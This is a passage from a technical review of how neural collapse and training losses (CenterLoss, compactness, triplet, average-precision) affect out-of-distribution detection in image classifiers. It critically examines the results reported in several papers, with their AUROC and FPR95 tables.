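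The experiments in *Linking Neural Collapse and L2 Normalization with Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Haas, Yolland and Rabus, 2022) agree with this calculation. According to Ben Ammar and colleagues' summary, collapsed networks detected unfamiliar inputs better, and L2 normalisation made the collapse happen sooner. A follow-up, *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization* (Haas, Yolland and Rabus, 2023), reports competitive detection after only 60 epochs of training for a ResNet-18 and 100 for a ResNet-50.

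Under the strong claim, normalisation should make detection worse, because it makes training align familiar activations faster. But the claim is about unfamiliar inputs, and faster collapse on the training images need not align those inputs with the class directions to the same degree. The experiment also doesn't establish that collapse caused the better detection, because normalisation changes the role of length at the same time.

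### Two losses that tighten classes

CenterLoss pulls every activation towards the centre c_y of its class. A network trained with it minimises

L_CE + α‖h − c_y‖²

The second term adds 2α(c_y − h) to the downhill direction, along every dimension of the activation. If the centre is (1.8, 0, 0.5), the activation (0.2, 0.3, 0.8) moves towards it in the third coordinate too. CenterLoss therefore removes variation within a class that cross-entropy would leave in the null space. The term doesn't include the weight vectors, so it tightens each class without directly aligning it with its class direction.

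Ray (2026), in the preprint *Don't Collapse Your Features*, reports that CenterLoss hurts detection. Ray uses a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and combines the Mahalanobis distance, the highest cosine with a class mean, and the entropy of the class probabilities into one score. The table gives AUROC in percent. The CIFAR-100 set here contains 50 classes, chosen because they have no counterpart in CIFAR-10.

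| Training | SVHN | CIFAR-100 subset | Random noise | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without CenterLoss, one run | 93.72 | 90.79 | 100.00 | 94.83 |
| With CenterLoss, same seed | 91.63 | 89.55 | 99.80 | 93.66 |
| With CenterLoss, mean of five seeds | 92.33 | 89.30 | 98.48 | 93.37 |

The evidence is thin because Ray trained the version without CenterLoss only once. The five runs with CenterLoss had averages between 92.1% and 94.5%, and the best of them came within 0.4 points of that single run. The CIFAR-100 subset gives the strongest support. The run without CenterLoss scored 1.5 points above the mean of the other five there, and their standard deviation was only 0.39 points. On SVHN the difference is about one standard deviation.

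A small extra network, trained on SVHN images and random noise, combines the three signals, so two of the three test sets contain kinds of images it had already seen. Ray did keep the individual SVHN test images separate. According to the paper's table, leaving SVHN out of this training raised the average AUROC from 93.66% to 93.77% and the SVHN AUROC from 91.63% to 92.22%. The text wrongly describes both changes as drops; the lower figure it quotes is for CIFAR-100. So the SVHN examples probably don't explain the high scores, but the mistake is a reason to be cautious about the paper's interpretation.

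Ray suggests that CenterLoss shrinks the space between classes, or that very tight clusters make the covariance matrix in the Mahalanobis distance unstable. The paper tests neither explanation. If the second is right, the problem lies partly in the detector, and a score that doesn't use a covariance matrix might avoid it.

Feng and colleagues found that tightening classes helps a great deal. Their compactness loss is cross-entropy with the logits replaced by

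−‖ĥ − ŵ_k‖² / s

where the hats mark vectors scaled to length one and s is a positive number that the network computes for each input. Since ‖ĥ − ŵ_k‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ_k, and the constant cancels in the softmax, this is the same as using logits of 2 cos θ_k / s. The loss directly trains familiar activations to align with their class directions and gives no reward for length. A second loss is meant to push the class directions apart, although the printed formula lacks the minus sign this requires.

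A ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100 with plain cross-entropy and scored with ODIN had an FPR95 of 77.2% and an AUROC of 78.1%. Training with the compactness loss alone gave 52.6% and 87.7%, and adding the separability loss gave 47.3% and 88.7%. The AUROC of the softmax score also improved, from 72.8% to 85.7%, so the gain doesn't depend on one detector.

Part of this advantage may come from a weak baseline. The cross-entropy network misclassified 30.5% of the CIFAR-100 test images, and the full method 25.4%. In a later comparison of losses, discussed below, a smaller ResNet-18 trained with ordinary cross-entropy misclassified 22.9%. Still, a loss that trains alignment directly did well, which would be surprising if the alignment of familiar inputs were itself the problem.

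### How tighter classes can help or hurt

The two results don't contradict each other, because tightening the familiar classes can affect unfamiliar inputs in different ways. Suppose a detector's scores for familiar and unfamiliar inputs each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the two averages are 2 apart. The AUROC is then 92.1%. If training halves the spread of the familiar scores and leaves the unfamiliar ones unchanged, the AUROC rises to 96.3%. If training also moves the unfamiliar scores closer, so that the averages are only 1 apart, the AUROC falls to 81.4%, even though the spread of the familiar scores is the same in both cases.

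Adding the clustering loss of Wu and colleagues to Outlier Exposure alone raised FPR95 on CIFAR-100 from 37.8% to 39.9%, but adding it when the Separation Loss was also present lowered FPR95 from 33.3% to 29.5%. Clustering familiar activations thus improved detection only when the Separation Loss held unfamiliar ones away from the class directions. Wu and colleagues' explanation is that clustering on its own barely widens the gap between the two groups, which accounts for the lack of improvement but not for the two-point rise in FPR95. They don't report the cosines for clustering alone, which would show whether it drew unfamiliar activations toward the class directions too.

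Tightening can also destroy information, since a fully collapsed layer keeps only the predicted class. Whether this harms a network depends on which layer collapses.

### Collapsing one layer and loosening another

Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, control collapse separately in two parts of a network. The encoder, which contains most of the layers, has an added loss that keeps its activations spread out:

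L_reg = −(1/N) Σ_n log min_{i≠n} ‖ĥ_n − ĥ_i‖

For each of the N images in a training batch, L_reg uses the distance from the image's activation to the nearest other activation, with all activations scaled to length one. L_reg becomes very large when two activations nearly coincide, so the activations of a class can't shrink to a point. The full objective is cross-entropy plus 0.05 L_reg.

A projector follows the encoder. Its two layers have weights that form an evenly spread arrangement and stay fixed during training. L2 normalisation of the projector's output encourages the outputs for each class to collapse towards a single point. The classifier and the detector, which uses the energy score, both take the projector's output as input.

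Harun and colleagues trained three kinds of network on 100 ImageNet classes and averaged FPR95 over eight unfamiliar sets. With the changed loss, it fell from 94.9% to 65.1% for VGG17, from 97.4% to 69.7% for ResNet-18 and from 90.2% to 83.2% for ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer. The baselines are surprisingly poor, since a detector that assigns scores at random has an FPR95 of 95%. The energy score did about as well as chance on the ordinary VGG17 and worse than chance on the ordinary ResNet-18. One possible reason is label smoothing, which all the networks used. It trains a network to give the correct class a probability somewhat below 100%, which limits the gaps between logits. The large gains therefore may not carry over to networks trained with cross-entropy without label smoothing.

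A comparison between layers of the same network avoids this problem. In VGG17, the collapsed projector had an FPR95 of 65.1%, and the encoder 87.6%. Harun and colleagues then trained new classifiers on each layer's activations to sort the same unfamiliar images into their own datasets' classes. The error was 41.9% for the encoder and 66.4% for the projector. Collapse thus made unfamiliar images easier to detect, but removed much of the information about what they showed.

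The information kept in the encoder may also help detection. Applying the spreading loss to the earlier layers improved the projector's FPR95 from 67.5% to 65.1%, even though the detector used a collapsed later layer. The difference is small, and the paper doesn't report how much the results vary across repeated runs.

Other variations of the VGG17 network show whether tight classes or aligned weight vectors matter more. In the table, spread measures how loosely each class's activations cluster, and mismatch measures how far the weight vectors are from aligning with the class means. Lower values of both mean stronger collapse.

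| Projector | Spread | Mismatch | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.393 | 0.468 | 65.1 |
| Trainable instead of fixed weights | 0.498 | 0.428 | 74.0 |
| No L2 normalisation | 0.579 | 0.349 | 68.9 |
| One layer instead of two | 0.375 | 0.500 | 87.4 |
| Wider layers | 0.320 | 0.376 | 69.7 |

The first three rows fit the paper's main conclusion that tighter classes improve detection. They also fit the opposite view of alignment, because detection was best where the weight vectors matched the class means least. The last two rows fit neither pattern neatly. Both have tighter classes than the full method but worse detection, and FPR95 is 22 points higher with a single projector layer. ViT-Tiny is another exception, since its detection improved although its classes became slightly looser, from 2.47 to 2.75.

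Harun and colleagues found a correlation of 0.77 between spread and detection error across the layers of VGG17. Tighter layers therefore tend to have lower error, but the variations above show that a tight last layer isn't enough for good detection. Testing the claim by Zöngür and colleagues directly would also require the angles of the unfamiliar activations, which these measures of collapse don't include.

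### Losses that stop pulling

If the main problem were that cross-entropy keeps pulling on activations after an image is correctly placed, networks trained with losses that stop at that point should detect unfamiliar inputs better. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş, 2026) compared cross-entropy with three other losses, two of which stop in this way.

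Triplet loss compares an image a with a positive image p from the same class and a negative image n from another class:

max(0, ‖h_a − h_p‖² − ‖h_a − h_n‖² + 1)

If the squared distances are 0.5 and 1.8, the loss is zero and the activations do not move. This network has no final layer, so it has no class directions.

Average-precision loss ranks the images of a batch by their score for a class. For each image of that class, it computes the share of images ranked at or above it that belong to the class, and the loss is 1 minus the average share. If the three images of a class rank first, second and fourth, the shares are 1, 1 and 0.75, and the loss is 0.083. The loss is zero once they fill the top three places. Until then, it moves an activation along combinations of the weight vectors, as cross-entropy does, because both losses act through the logits.

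Prototype loss keeps pulling each activation h toward a learned point for its class. It applies cross-entropy to logits of −τ‖h − m_k‖², where m_k is the point for class k, and adds a weak version of CenterLoss.

Genç and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 five times with each loss, using the same benchmark as Zhang and colleagues. ImageNet-200 is a subset of ImageNet with 200 classes. The table gives the average AUROC in percent.

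| Loss | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 88.23 | 90.98 | 80.94 | 80.46 | 83.54 | 91.16 |
| Prototype | 87.87 | 91.28 | 79.95 | 79.85 | 80.78 | 89.73 |
| Triplet | 88.85 | 92.25 | 76.95 | 80.50 | 74.44 | 84.70 |
| Average precision | 88.80 | 92.34 | 79.32 | 77.68 | 82.47 | 90.54 |

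Cross-entropy is clearly worse than the two losses that stop pulling only on CIFAR-10, where it scores about 0.6 points lower on near-OOD inputs and 1.3 lower on far-OOD ones. On ImageNet-200 it is best for both groups, and on CIFAR-100 it is best for near-OOD inputs and practically tied with triplet loss for far-OOD ones.

The losses in the table are hard to compare directly because they don't all use the same detection score. Triplet loss uses the distance to the nearest training activation, and the others use the softmax probabilities. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, a nearest-neighbour score did better than the softmax score even when both used a cross-entropy network, so the score alone could explain the triplet result there. The triplet network also classifies only 68.1% of ImageNet-200 images correctly, against 86.7% for the cross-entropy network, so its poor detection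 on that dataset may be due to poor training rather than the geometry of its activations.

Average-precision loss allows a fairer comparison because its accuracy is almost the same as that of cross-entropy, and both use the entropy of the softmax probabilities as the detection score on all three data sets. Its detection results were up to 1.4 points better than those of cross-entropy on CIFAR-10, but 1.6 and 2.8 points worse on CIFAR-100 and 1.1 and 0.6 points worse on ImageNet-200. If missed detections were largely caused by cross-entropy endlessly pulling activations toward the class directions, average-precision loss should have had a more consistent advantage.

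Squared error, which trains the outputs towards fixed target values, also failed to beat cross-entropy in Harun and colleagues' VGG17 network, where its FPR95 was 6.7 points higher. Neither comparison measured how closely activations for unfamiliar inputs align with class directions, so these losses may have left the alignment largely intact.
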